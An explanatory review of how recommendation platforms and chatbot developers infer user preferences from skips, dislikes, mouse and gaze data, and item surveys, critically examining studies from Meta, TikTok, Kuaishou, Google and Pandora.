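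Kamalzadeh, Baur and Möller (2012), in *A Survey on Music Listening and Management Behaviours*, asked people about their listening, though not about particular skips. How much respondents cared about a song's mood or familiarity depended on what they were doing, so it is plausible that people skip some songs because they don't suit the moment. Respondents also generally preferred to interact with the player as little as possible, so they may let an unwanted song play to the end.

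How strongly a skip, or the lack of one, indicates what a listener wants depends on how much attention they are paying. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all songs are unwanted. An attentive listener skips 80% of the unwanted songs and 20% of the wanted ones, while someone busy cooking skips 10% and 1%. A song that the attentive listener lets play has a 20% chance of being unwanted. For the cook, the chance is 48%, close to the original 50%, so the lack of a skip is almost no evidence that the song is wanted. But a song that the cook skips has a 91% chance of being unwanted, compared with 80% for the attentive listener.

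"Unwanted" here refers to a single play of a song. Someone who skips a favourite because she heard it an hour ago still likes the song, just as the user who hid last week's recipe did not dislike recipes in general.

### Mouse and eye movements over chatbot answers

Most chatbot answers have nothing to skip to and few links to click. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) looked for passive signals in how people read the answers. Their dataset has 1,336 questions from 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

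Each worker chose a topic they might have heard of but not know well, and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw answers from two different models side by side and chose the better one. For the other 641, the worker saw one answer, scored it from 1 to 5 and compared it with the previous answer. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character they were looking at. The workers whose behaviour was recorded also judged the answers, unlike in the search study.

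Workers spent less time on the answers they rejected and stopped reading them earlier. Mouse movements were most useful for long answers, because workers had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. With short answers, the mouse often didn't follow their eyes, and the researchers' model relied more on gaze. Workers also read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, so a short reading time didn't mean the same thing on both sides.

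Chang and colleagues then trained several reward models to predict which of the two answers a worker would choose. Some took the text as input. Others were random forests, which combine the predictions of many simple decision trees, and took only the mouse and gaze measurements and the text lengths. The table shows how often each model predicted the worker's choice correctly. The last column shows how much a set of chatbots improved, on a 10-point scale, after training on that model's predictions.

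| Source of the preferences | Correct predictions | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | 55% | 0.12 |
| Text model, with mouse and gaze added | 59% | 0.20 |
| Random forest, all measurements | 61% | – |
| Random forest, selected measurements without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Random forest, selected measurements without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Random forest, selected mouse and gaze measurements | 64% | 0.19 |
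| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The paper's main claim is that mouse and gaze data raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. But the 55% came from a text model, and the 64% came from a random forest that never reads the answers. When the researchers gave the same measurements to the text model, its accuracy rose only to 59%. They also used all the data, including the choices they later tested on, to pick the 50 most useful measurements, which tends to inflate the result. Without that selection, the random forest scored 61%. The signals probably contain information about preferences, but with 695 pairs, chance could move any of these figures by three or four points.

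Part of the signal may also come from the act of choosing. Some measurements cover the time when workers were marking their preference, and a worker who had already decided might look back at the preferred answer. Ordinary users are not asked to choose, so developers could not expect this part of the signal from them.

The signals were much weaker when a worker saw only one answer. The random forest explained about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5, partly because some workers scored more generously than others and workers rarely changed their score within a session. It did better, at 63%, at predicting whether the worker preferred the current answer or the previous one. As with search results, passive signals were more informative about which of two things a person preferred than about whether either was good.

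To test whether better predictions lead to better chatbots, Chang and colleagues trained eight small open models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters each. They first trained every model to imitate the collected answers. They then applied a variant of direct preference optimisation to the pairs, using each reward model in turn to choose the preferred answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers the models gave to 300 other questions before and after this last stage.

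The paper reports that passive signals nearly tripled the improvement, from 0.12 to 0.35. That gain came from the random forest without gaze data. The more accurate one, which used gaze data and scored 64%, led to a gain of 0.19. With standard errors of about 0.05 on each figure, that is not clearly better than 0.12. The researchers suspect that this model had learned from noise in the gaze data.

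The workers' own choices produced a gain of only 0.11, which is odd because the random forests had learned to imitate those choices and got more than a third of them wrong. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method. The reward models gave a confidence for each prediction, so training could put more weight on the clearest pairs, but the workers' choices came without confidences. This can't be the whole explanation, since the text model also supplied confidences and did little better than the workers' choices. The result doesn't show that mouse movements are better training data than preference labels, because the two weren't compared under the same training method.

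The researchers also had human judges check one of the eight models. Two workers rated each of its answers to 30 questions, before and after training. When training used the mouse-and-gaze random forest, the workers scored the trained version higher 37% of the time and lower 15%. When it used the text model, they scored the trained version higher 25% of the time and lower 32%. This supports the general approach, but the workers agreed only weakly with each other, and the check did not include the random forest that produced the 0.35 figure.

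The sample and the task rules limit what the study can show about ordinary users. Before the researchers excluded 24 workers for poor data, 27 people had done 80% of the tasks, so a few people's reading habits could have shaped the results. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer before moving on. They couldn't leave as soon as they had what they needed, so we can't tell from the study whether a short visit to a chatbot is a good or bad abandonment. They also hadn't brought a problem of their own, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

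Reading time may mean something different when people have a problem to solve. A programmer may spend ten minutes trying to make a bad answer work, but only ten seconds on a good one. Joachims and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on reading time. One found that people spent longer on news stories that interested them, while another found that reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant to a search, because it varied so much between people and tasks.

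A reward model that needs mouse data also can't score an answer until someone has read it, so developers would have to show each new batch of answers to users. A reward model that needs only text can score millions of answers that nobody has seen. Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use facial expressions and hand gestures as well, and they warn that work like theirs could encourage companies to track people without consent.

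### When a skip is evidence of dislike

Skips of full-screen videos avoid one problem with search results, because the viewer has almost certainly seen what they skipped. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Chinese video app Kuaishou counts any view shorter than three seconds as negative feedback. Viewers can often reject a clip in that time, but they may also skip it because they recognise it from the day before.

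A searcher who passes over two results and clicks on the third has usually looked at all three, so her click shows which one she prefers. A viewer who skips a video can't see the next one, so a single skip gives no such comparison. But if she skips one cooking video and then watches another to the end, a recommender can compare the two, and her behavior suggests that she doesn't dislike cooking videos in general. If she skips both, she may just want something else that evening.

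Repeated skips help to separate dislike from temporary reasons for skipping. If a viewer skips cooking videos on many different days but watches other things in the same sessions, it's unlikely that she was in the wrong mood or had already seen the clip every time. But repetition doesn't help with a viewer who habitually lets videos run while she does something else. A recommender can't conclude that she wanted them, however many she leaves playing.

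## What platforms learn by asking users directly

When a platform can't tell whether a viewer wanted the videos she left playing, it can ask her. Nobody will answer a question about every video, so platforms ask about a tiny share of what they show and train a model to predict how users would have answered about the rest.

### From one question to a ranking score

The platform first picks views at random and shows a question with each, such as "Was this video worth your time?" Random selection, unlike hiding, gives a forgettable post the same chance of a rating as an infuriating one. The platform then turns the answers into labels, for example by counting 4 or 5 out of 5 as a yes. It trains a model to predict the label from what it knows about the viewer, the item and her likely behaviour. Finally, it runs this model on every item it might show and adds the result to the ranking score:

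ranking score = w × P(yes) + weighted predictions of other acts

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this formula for TikTok, with a separate term for each survey answer that the model predicts. If the weight w is 1 and the model predicts a 70% chance of a yes for one video and 40% for another, the second video ranks higher only if its combined score on likes, shares and the other signals is more than 0.3 above the first video's. Engineers still choose w by hand, but a random survey can estimate the share of items that users want, which a developer who uses a button as an anchor variable would otherwise have to guess.

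YouTube and Facebook have for years used models that predict users' survey answers. YouTube asked viewers what they thought of particular videos. In 2019, its engineers described how they predicted the answers with a neural network and used the predictions in ranking. Facebook asked whether posts were "worth your time" and whether they were good or bad for the world. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* cites internal Facebook documents on both questions. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A 2020 analysis found that users rated the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. Users may enjoy posts that they think are bad for the world, so this second question doesn't measure what they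 want to see.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind that review said they already used item-level surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a more recent commentary on feed design, describes surveys as far from pervasive in recommendation. The accounts may differ because the workshop probably attracted companies that were already interested in the subject. Companies worry about small samples, inconsistent answers and annoying people with interruptions, and they often use surveys to track general sentiment rather than to rank content. Pinterest asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "personal relevance" and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch, which can expose a model that attracts clicks with content people don't value.

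### Meta's survey model for Reels

In 2026 Meta described in unusual detail a survey model for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the user has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users give thousands of answers a day, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences between the people who respond and those who don't, then converts each answer to a yes or a no.

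A few thousand answers a day are too few to train a large ranking model. Reels already had one, trained on behaviour, which predicts what a user will do with each video. Meta added a small layer that takes those predictions as inputs and learns which combinations go with a yes answer. It might learn that a long predicted viewing time means little when the user is unlikely to share the video. The layer estimates the probability that the video matches the user's interests. The final ranking formula uses that estimate to give likely matches a modest boost and move unlikely ones down. Meta also uses these interest predictions earlier, when the system gathers candidate videos, because a niche video that never becomes a candidate can't benefit from a boost.

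Meta had previously inferred interest with a simpler rule, which it calls a heuristic. It compared both methods with users' actual answers.

| Measure | Old heuristic | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users called a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of users' matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

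These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. Out of 1,000 videos, the old heuristic would select 369, of which 178 would be matches, while the survey model would select 411, of which 260 would be matches. Selecting videos at random would give a precision of 39%, so the heuristic's 48.3% was only a modest improvement. Always guessing "no match" would have given an accuracy of 61%, higher than the heuristic's.

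Meta then tested the survey model on more than 10 million users. Compared with the control group, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and high ratings rose by 5.4%. Assuming these are relative changes, as is usual in such reports, a 20% share of low ratings would fall to about 18.6%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%.

The improvement in ratings shows that the model works on live traffic, but Meta measured it with the same question whose answers the model was trained to predict. A different question might have shown a smaller improvement. Engagement also rose, so the better ratings didn't come with less activity on the app. That rise can't show that users were better off, because Meta built the model on the premise that engagement is an unreliable guide to what people care about.

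### Asking people whether they will come back

Other researchers at Meta tested how much the choice of question matters. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a personalised video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They ran three surveys under the same conditions and collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One used the question about interests, another asked whether the video was worth the user's time, and the third asked how likely users were to come back to the platform for more posts like that one.

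They wanted to know which survey answer was most useful for predicting whether a user would return the next day. They first trained a model on the user's activity that day and over the past 28 days, her reaction to the video, and facts about her and the video. They then added the answers to one survey at a time.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
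|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| With match to interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| With likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a clear difference. The other answers could still be accurate, because a user can find a video well worth her time and have no plans to open the app tomorrow. Conversely, a user who struggles to stay away from a feed should answer "very likely" even if she wishes she could stop. The question about returning asks people to forecast their behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the answers help to predict it. But they are a less direct measure of whether a user wanted the video than answers about whether it was worth her time.

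The surveys overlapped. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content, the answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with match to interests, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The answers about returning were closer to "worth your time" for videos on subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself, and closer to match to interests for videos on celebrities, technology and fashion. A company's choice of question can therefore change which kinds of video its model promotes.

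For a live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict whether a user would say they were likely or unlikely to return. They left out neutral answers, which had made the predictions worse. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 got a boost, those below 0.38 moved down, and the rest kept their places. The researchers set the upper threshold so that users would feel positive about returning for 80% of the boosted videos, and the lower one so that users would feel negative about returning for 60% of the demoted videos. They therefore accepted that up to 40% of demotions could be mistakes.

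Over 14 days, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%, reported content by 1.36% and the skip rate by 0.19%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%. The paper gives these figures as percentage points, but "not interested" presses are so rare that they are presumably relative changes. "Not interested" presses and reports fell by much more than skips, which might mean that they match survey answers more closely than skips do. But the model's inputs included indicators of negative feedback, so it may just have become better at avoiding videos that people reject with a button.

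### Weak predictions and changeable answers

Most of the survey answers used in a feed are predicted, and the predictions can be weak. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, one platform told the workshop that its predicted and actual answers typically have a correlation of about 0.2. If half of all answers are yes and the model predicts yes half the time, that correlation means the model is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Meta's figures for Reels imply correlations of about 0.14 for the old heuristic and 0.41 for the survey model. These are calculated from yes-or-no labels, so they may not be strictly comparable with the other platform's figure, but they suggest that correlations above 0.2 are possible.

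A weak prediction can still improve a feed that shows each user hundreds of items, because random errors tend to cancel out, but systematic errors accumulate. If a model overestimates how much people want political posts, each additional political post makes the feed worse. Several platforms at the workshop found that the same model performed differently on different content, such as cats and politics, or for different users. They suggested collecting more answers from users where the model does badly.

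Users' answers depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often seen answers differ significantly when users were asked "Does this post make you angry?" and when they were asked whether it would make other people angry. People may admit a reaction more readily when they attribute it to someone else. The review notes that a platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If that is right, the answers were poor independent evidence that users objected to misinformation.

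Answers also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. Participants said it was hard to get anything other than a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. If nearly every post passes, the answers can't help a ranker choose between posts. YouTube used a scale of "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This separates acceptable videos from excellent ones, but "not good" is the only negative option, so YouTube can't tell a mildly disappointing video from one the viewer never wants to see again. Only about 39% of Meta's answers on Reels counted as a yes, which suggests bunching isn't inevitable, although that share depends on where Meta drew the line between yes and no.

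Surveys about the service as a whole have the opposite problem, because their results hardly change. Two platforms used them to judge ranking changes, most of which had effects too small to detect reliably. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5% compared with users who kept the old ranking. A survey of 100,000 people about the same change found no difference in general well-being.

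Meta's 6.84% fall in low ratings therefore doesn't imply a similar gain in satisfaction with Facebook. A user's view of the app also depends on her friends, her habits and years of earlier use, so a slightly better selection of videos may not change it. Such experiments can also miss real effects. For example, if a new ranking changes what publishers make, users under the old ranking will see the new material too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the change.

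### People who don't answer

Random selection loses much of its advantage if few of the selected people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou attaches a question to about 0.5% of video views and that users click on fewer than 2% of these questions, which yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

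Suppose a platform sends one question to each of 500 heavy users and 500 light users. Heavy users are happier with the service and more willing to answer.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Users asked | 500 | 500 |
| Satisfied | 400 (80%) | 200 (40%) |
| Users who answer | 100 (20%) | 25 (5%) |
| Answers of "satisfied" | 80 | 10 |

The platform receives 125 answers, of which 90 (72%) are "satisfied". The true figure is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The raw result is too high because heavy users make up half of the sample but give four-fifths of the answers.

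Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each answer by the probability that someone in that group would give one. An answer from a heavy user counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times and one from a light user counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times:

estimate = (80 × 5 + 10 × 20) / (100 × 5 + 25 × 20) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

The correction works here because satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to answer. Suppose instead that 22.5% of satisfied heavy users answer but only 10% of dissatisfied ones, and that among light users the rates are 8% and 3%. The platform still gets 100 answers from heavy users and 25 from light users, so it uses the same weights. But 90 of the first group's answers and 16 of the second's are now "satisfied":

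estimate = (90 × 5 + 16 × 20) / 1,000 = 77%

The weighted result is now further from the truth than the raw result was in the first case. The platform can't detect this from the response rates, because they are the same as before. Dividing users into more groups helps only if the new groups better separate happy users from unhappy ones.

A platform also has to decide whose satisfaction to measure. In the example, every user gets one question. A company that samples views instead will question heavy users more often because they watch more. If they account for nine in ten views, and everyone answers, the result will be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. That is the correct figure for the average view, but it gives little weight to light users, who are less satisfied.

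TikTok estimates how likely each user is to answer a survey about each video. Yu and colleagues trained a model to do this, relying heavily on how many surveys the user had answered before, and used its predictions to weight the training data for the survey model, which predicts dislike. They scored the survey model by how often it predicted a higher chance of dislike for a video the user had said she disliked than for one she hadn't. Guessing would score 50%. Weighting raised the score from 74% to 77% overall, and from 71% to 86% in the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely.

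This is good evidence that the weighting helps with reluctant users, but the researchers could test it only on those who eventually answered. Someone who answers one survey in fifty may differ from someone who never answers. Bakhshi and colleagues had the same problem. They weighted answers by traits such as age, region, activity and time on the platform, then checked that the people who answered resembled everyone else on those traits. They couldn't check whether the two groups were similarly satisfied, because they knew satisfaction only for people who had answered.

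Some evidence suggests that unhappy people do stay silent. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (Park, Cha and Rhim, 2018) studied about 167,000 chats between customers and Samsung's support staff. Customers rated only 16.2% of the chats, and 79.7% of those ratings were neutral or positive. The researchers trained a neural network on the rated chats to recognise dissatisfied customers from their words and from the pauses in the conversation. The network classified only 45.5% of the customers in the unrated chats as neutral or positive.

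The true gap may be smaller. Park and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of dissatisfied and other customers, so a network that had learned nothing would label about half of any group dissatisfied. Based on its published error rates, it would have labeled about 33% of the raters dissatisfied, although only 20% were, so it is fairer to compare 33% of raters with 54.5% of non-raters. Three people also read 100 of the unrated chats, and their judgments agreed only modestly with the network's labels, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The non-raters were probably less happy, but the study can't establish by how much. If feed users behave the same way, weighting by activity will leave estimates of their satisfaction too high, as in the 77% example.

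Weighting can't correct for users who never see the question, because their probability of answering is zero. Kuaishou shows its survey question only after a user has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, so that the answer reflects a meaningful viewing experience. By then, nearly everyone whose quick exit Kuaishou counts as negative feedback has gone. In a seven-day test, Li and colleagues found that training the ranker on survey answers reduced "dissatisfied" answers by 0.65% in one part of the app and 1.13% in another. Those figures cover only viewers who stayed long enough to be asked. Meta's survey of likely return avoids this gap because the researchers also asked about skipped videos.

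### When people engage with what they say they don't want

Asking users is worth the extra trouble only if their survey answers sometimes differ from their behaviour. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users through a website for paid online tasks. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it (yes, indifferent or no).

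Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). For political tweets, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. The second is roughly what we would see if an engagement-ranked political tweet was rated higher than one from the chronological feed in 45% of random pairings instead of 50%. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking, so we might have expected them to say they clearly preferred its choices.

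The political tweets that the algorithm selected were angrier. Across both kinds of tweet, readers felt angrier after reading the engagement-ranked ones and thought less of their political opponents. People may stop to read and answer such tweets even though they wish they saw fewer of them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that also agrees with them more often. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed contained much less hostility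 and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it can't show what a platform could achieve with thousands, which might include polite tweets from opponents that readers would welcome.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values. The values that made X's algorithm more likely to promote a post had a correlation of −0.15 with users'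 own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of the mismatch. The posts that people liked and reposted generally fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Some of these replies were presumably objections, which are a kind of complaint, yet an engagement-based ranker counts them in the post's favour. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply was worth up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore receive more of them. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. Their behavioural data included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people,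 and replies were a small share of the total. General values are also an imperfect guide to what someone wants to see, since a person who cares most about helping others may still open X to read about football.

### Whether to believe the answer or the behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do more than what they say, because answering a question has no consequences for the person answering, who may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. The Twitter users who said they didn't want angry political tweets may have been embarrassed to admit they enjoyed them. Others may have answered carelessly after rating twenty tweets in a row. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that some TikTok users may answer at random. The opposite argument is that a question makes people stop and think, so their answers reflect considered wishes that they don't always act on while scrolling.

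Comparing survey answers with users' behavior can't establish which measures satisfaction more accurately. Li and colleagues validated Kuaishou's survey by showing that users engaged less than usual with videos they called dissatisfying and more than usual with those they called satisfying. Yet they had introduced the survey because they considered engagement a noisy and biased measure of satisfaction. Yu and colleagues used reports and dislikes to test how well their model ranked videos for individual users, because hardly anyone answers enough surveys for a direct test. Such tests can't show which measure is wrong when the two disagree, and if they agreed closely, the survey would be redundant.

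Surveys are also biased, but in different ways from behavioural data. Hides come disproportionately from people who are annoyed and know where the button is, whereas Samsung's ratings probably came disproportionately from people who were content. If a change to a feed reduces both hides and low survey ratings, the improvement is unlikely to be due merely to who responded. Both kinds of measure improved after TikTok launched its survey model, with dislikes falling by 2.57%, reports by 1.75% and survey complaints about inappropriate videos by 2.06%.

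When behaviour and survey answers disagree, as they did on political tweets, the better measure depends on what the platform is trying to learn. Behaviour is more direct evidence of what will hold users' attention. Answers to a question about a specific item are better evidence of whether users wanted it in their own judgment, provided that the question asks for that judgment and that people who ignore it feel much the same as those who answer.

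## Platform experiments that rank content on negative feedback

A platform can also test a negative signal by using it to rank content for some users and checking whether they like their feeds better. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a service. The groups start out alike on average, so any systematic difference that appears later comes from the version they used.

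### Facebook's dislike predictor

In one experiment, Facebook trained a model to predict whether a viewer would dismiss a post by clicking the small X in its corner, and used the prediction in ranking. Compared with the control group, the "worth your time" survey measure rose by 3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9% and "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. The prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. These figures come from leaked company documents, which Cunningham and colleagues (2024) summarise in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*.

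The test is good evidence that the X measures something users care about, because Facebook trained on button presses and measured the result with survey questions. Meta's test on Reels used the same question for training and measurement. If people had pressed the X mostly by accident, ranking on it would not have made more posts seem worth their time. The gains are modest. If 60% of answers were favourable before, a relative rise of 3.3% would bring the share to about 62%.

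Survey answers improved even though negative reactions on Facebook were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. Most platforms at the workshop behind the review said that no more than a few percent of their users use any ranking control other than "follow". One had raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as showing the control on every item, as Facebook did with the X. Even so, most people who answer a survey have probably never dismissed a post. The improvement in their answers suggests that people who press the X dislike many of the same things as people who don't, so selection bias did not make the signal useless.

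Facebook also added up the negative reactions to each account's posts. When many different kinds of people reacted badly to an account's posts, the posts were usually low quality. Using this information shifted answers to questions such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%. Dislikes from a single group may show only that the group disagrees with the author.

### Teaching a recommender what not to suggest

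Before ranking content, a large service uses a faster model to retrieve a few hundred candidates from a huge catalogue. Retrieval models usually learn only from what people liked or watched, which leaves dislikes to the ranking stage. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) also trained the retrieval model on negative feedback, for a Google service that offers short-form content to billions of users.

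Their model condenses a user's history into a list of numbers, s, and represents each item y by another list, v_y. The probability of recommending the item is

p(y | s) = exp(s · v_y) / sum over all items j of exp(s · v_j)

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For an item with positive feedback, the usual loss is −log p, which shrinks as the model makes the item more probable. Wang and colleagues added a "not-to-recommend" loss, −log(1 − p), for each item the user disliked or skipped. The full loss is

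loss = sum over positive items of r × (−log p) + sum over negative items of w × (−log(1 − p))

The engineers choose the weights r and w, for example to make a deliberate dislike count for more than a skip.

The new loss concentrates training on unwanted items that the model might still recommend. Lowering a disliked item's probability from 10% to 1% reduces the loss by about 0.095, while lowering it from 1% to 0.1% reduces it by only 0.009. A simpler method would keep the usual loss and give disliked items a negative weight, but the loss could then fall without limit. Each time the model made a disliked item ten times less probable, the loss would drop by another 2.3, even if the item already had no realistic chance of appearing.

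Wang and colleagues compared several ways of using dislikes. The table shows the change in the dislike rate on the service's homepage relative to a model that ignored dislikes, along with the results of a simulation described below.

| How the retrieval model used dislikes | Change in dislike rate, live test | Change in similar items after a simulated dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Removed disliked items from the user's history | −0.84% | – |
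| As an input only | −0.34% (not significant) | −23% |
| As an input and in the training loss | −2.44% | −61% by topic, −64% by creator |

Later stages of the system responded to dislikes in every group, so the live figures measure only the added effect of changing retrieval. Repeated dislikes of the same creator fell by 9.6%, but that would happen almost automatically if the service showed fewer of that creator's videos. The 2.05% drop in the number of people who dismissed an item is a better sign, because the researchers had not trained the model on dismissals.

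The simulation measures whether the recommender reacts to a dislike. Logs can't easily show this, because a person who presses the button may also change what she watches next. Wang and colleagues therefore created 2,000 simulated users, each of whom watched 49 recommended items at random. At the 50th item, the researchers split each history into two copies. The user watched the item for a long time in both, but pressed dislike in only one. The researchers then compared the next recommendations. For every 10 that would have come from that item's creator without the dislike, about 4 did after it when dislikes were part of the training loss, and about 8 did when they were only an input.

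The model that received dislikes only as an input had learned entirely from positive feedback, yet it recommended 23% fewer similar items after a dislike. In its training data, people who disliked an item must have gone on to enjoy fewer items like it. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of real dissatisfaction. Part of the pattern could come from the rest of the system, which may have stopped showing similar videos after a dislike, leaving users fewer to enjoy.

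Platforms can respond too strongly to negative feedback, since someone who dislikes one video by a favourite creator may not want to lose most of the others. Instagram has tested a control that lets users name the interest they want to see less of, which avoids some of the guesswork about what they disliked. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that when Instagram also demoted similar items in its ordinary recommendations, the unwanted interest reappeared less often than in a randomly assigned comparison group.

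### Skips as training labels

In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, training on skipped items raised a measure they call overall user enjoyment by 0.40%, and repeated skips of the same creator fell by 1.44%. The number of people using the service for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61%. Under the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, that last increase could be a good or bad sign, since people also stay longer on a feed they find hard to leave.

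Kuaishou instead used skips in the ranking stage. Pan and colleagues gave each past view up to three labels based on how long it lasted. A view under three seconds got a negative label, which they call a "glance", regardless of the video's length. A view longer than those of 50% of the video's other viewers counted as positive, and one longer than 60% counted as more strongly positive. Comparing viewers of the same video matters because 20 seconds is nearly all of a short clip but only the start of a long one.

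The model uses the sequence of labelled views, together with facts about the user and the video, to predict the probability of each label for a new video. The ranking score includes all three predictions and gives the glance prediction a negative weight.

In a seven-day A/B test on 5% of users, time spent in the app rose by about 0.15%, the number of active users by 0.055% and likes by 0.042%. Presses of "reduce similar videos" fell by 0.251%, and the number of people who pressed it by 0.049%. For someone who uses the app for an hour a day, 0.15% is about five seconds. Changes this small can matter to a company of Kuaishou's size, but the paper gives no margins of error.

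The questionnaire results show the same pattern, with one exception. Dislikes fell by 1.552% and positive feedback rose by 1.060%, but the change in negative feedback appears as a 0.089% fall in the text and a 0.089% rise in the table.

The test also can't isolate the value of skips. Pan and colleagues removed the whole component that reads labelled views from the control group's model, so it lost the two positive labels along with the negative one. Better use of long views could account for some or all of the improvement.

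Presses of "reduce similar videos" fell by 2.182% on the page where users choose from two columns of videos, compared with 0.093% on the page that plays one video after another. One possible reason is that a quick exit means more when the viewer picked the video. Someone who chooses a video and leaves within three seconds has probably found that it wasn't what she expected.

### Why a model of likes can't simply be reversed

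Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CONREC* that a developer can't find a user's dislikes by looking at the bottom of a model's ranking of what she likes, because a lack of positive feedback usually means that the user is neutral. Suppose a shopper likes 50 of 1,000 products, dislikes 10 and doesn't care about the other 940. Even a model that identified every product she likes would leave 950 others. She dislikes only about 1% of these, and the developer would need examples of real dislikes to find them.

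To learn that a listener likes a song, a music recommendation model needs another song for contrast, and developers often pick one at random. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) replaced the random songs with ones that listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, had rejected. They used a song that the listener had given a thumbs-down on the same station on the same day, or a skipped song if there was none.

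The test used pairs of songs from the same station, one with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down from the same listener. Without the real rejections in training, the model picked the liked song less often, by 6.3 percentage points on Pandora's data and 5.4 on Spotify's. Leaving negative feedback out of the model's inputs lowered that rate by only about half a point. As at Google, negative feedback was most useful as a signal for the model to learn to predict or avoid. Negative feedback also cut training time by about 60%.

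Random songs are too easy to tell from liked ones because they often come from a different genre. Even the model trained on them could tell them apart more than 99% of the time. Mei and colleagues tried drawing many random songs and using whichever one the model rated highest as the negative example, but this never worked as well as training on real rejections. Drawing more songs helped up to about 1,000 and then began to hurt, probably because the top-rated song was more likely to be one the listener would have enjoyed.

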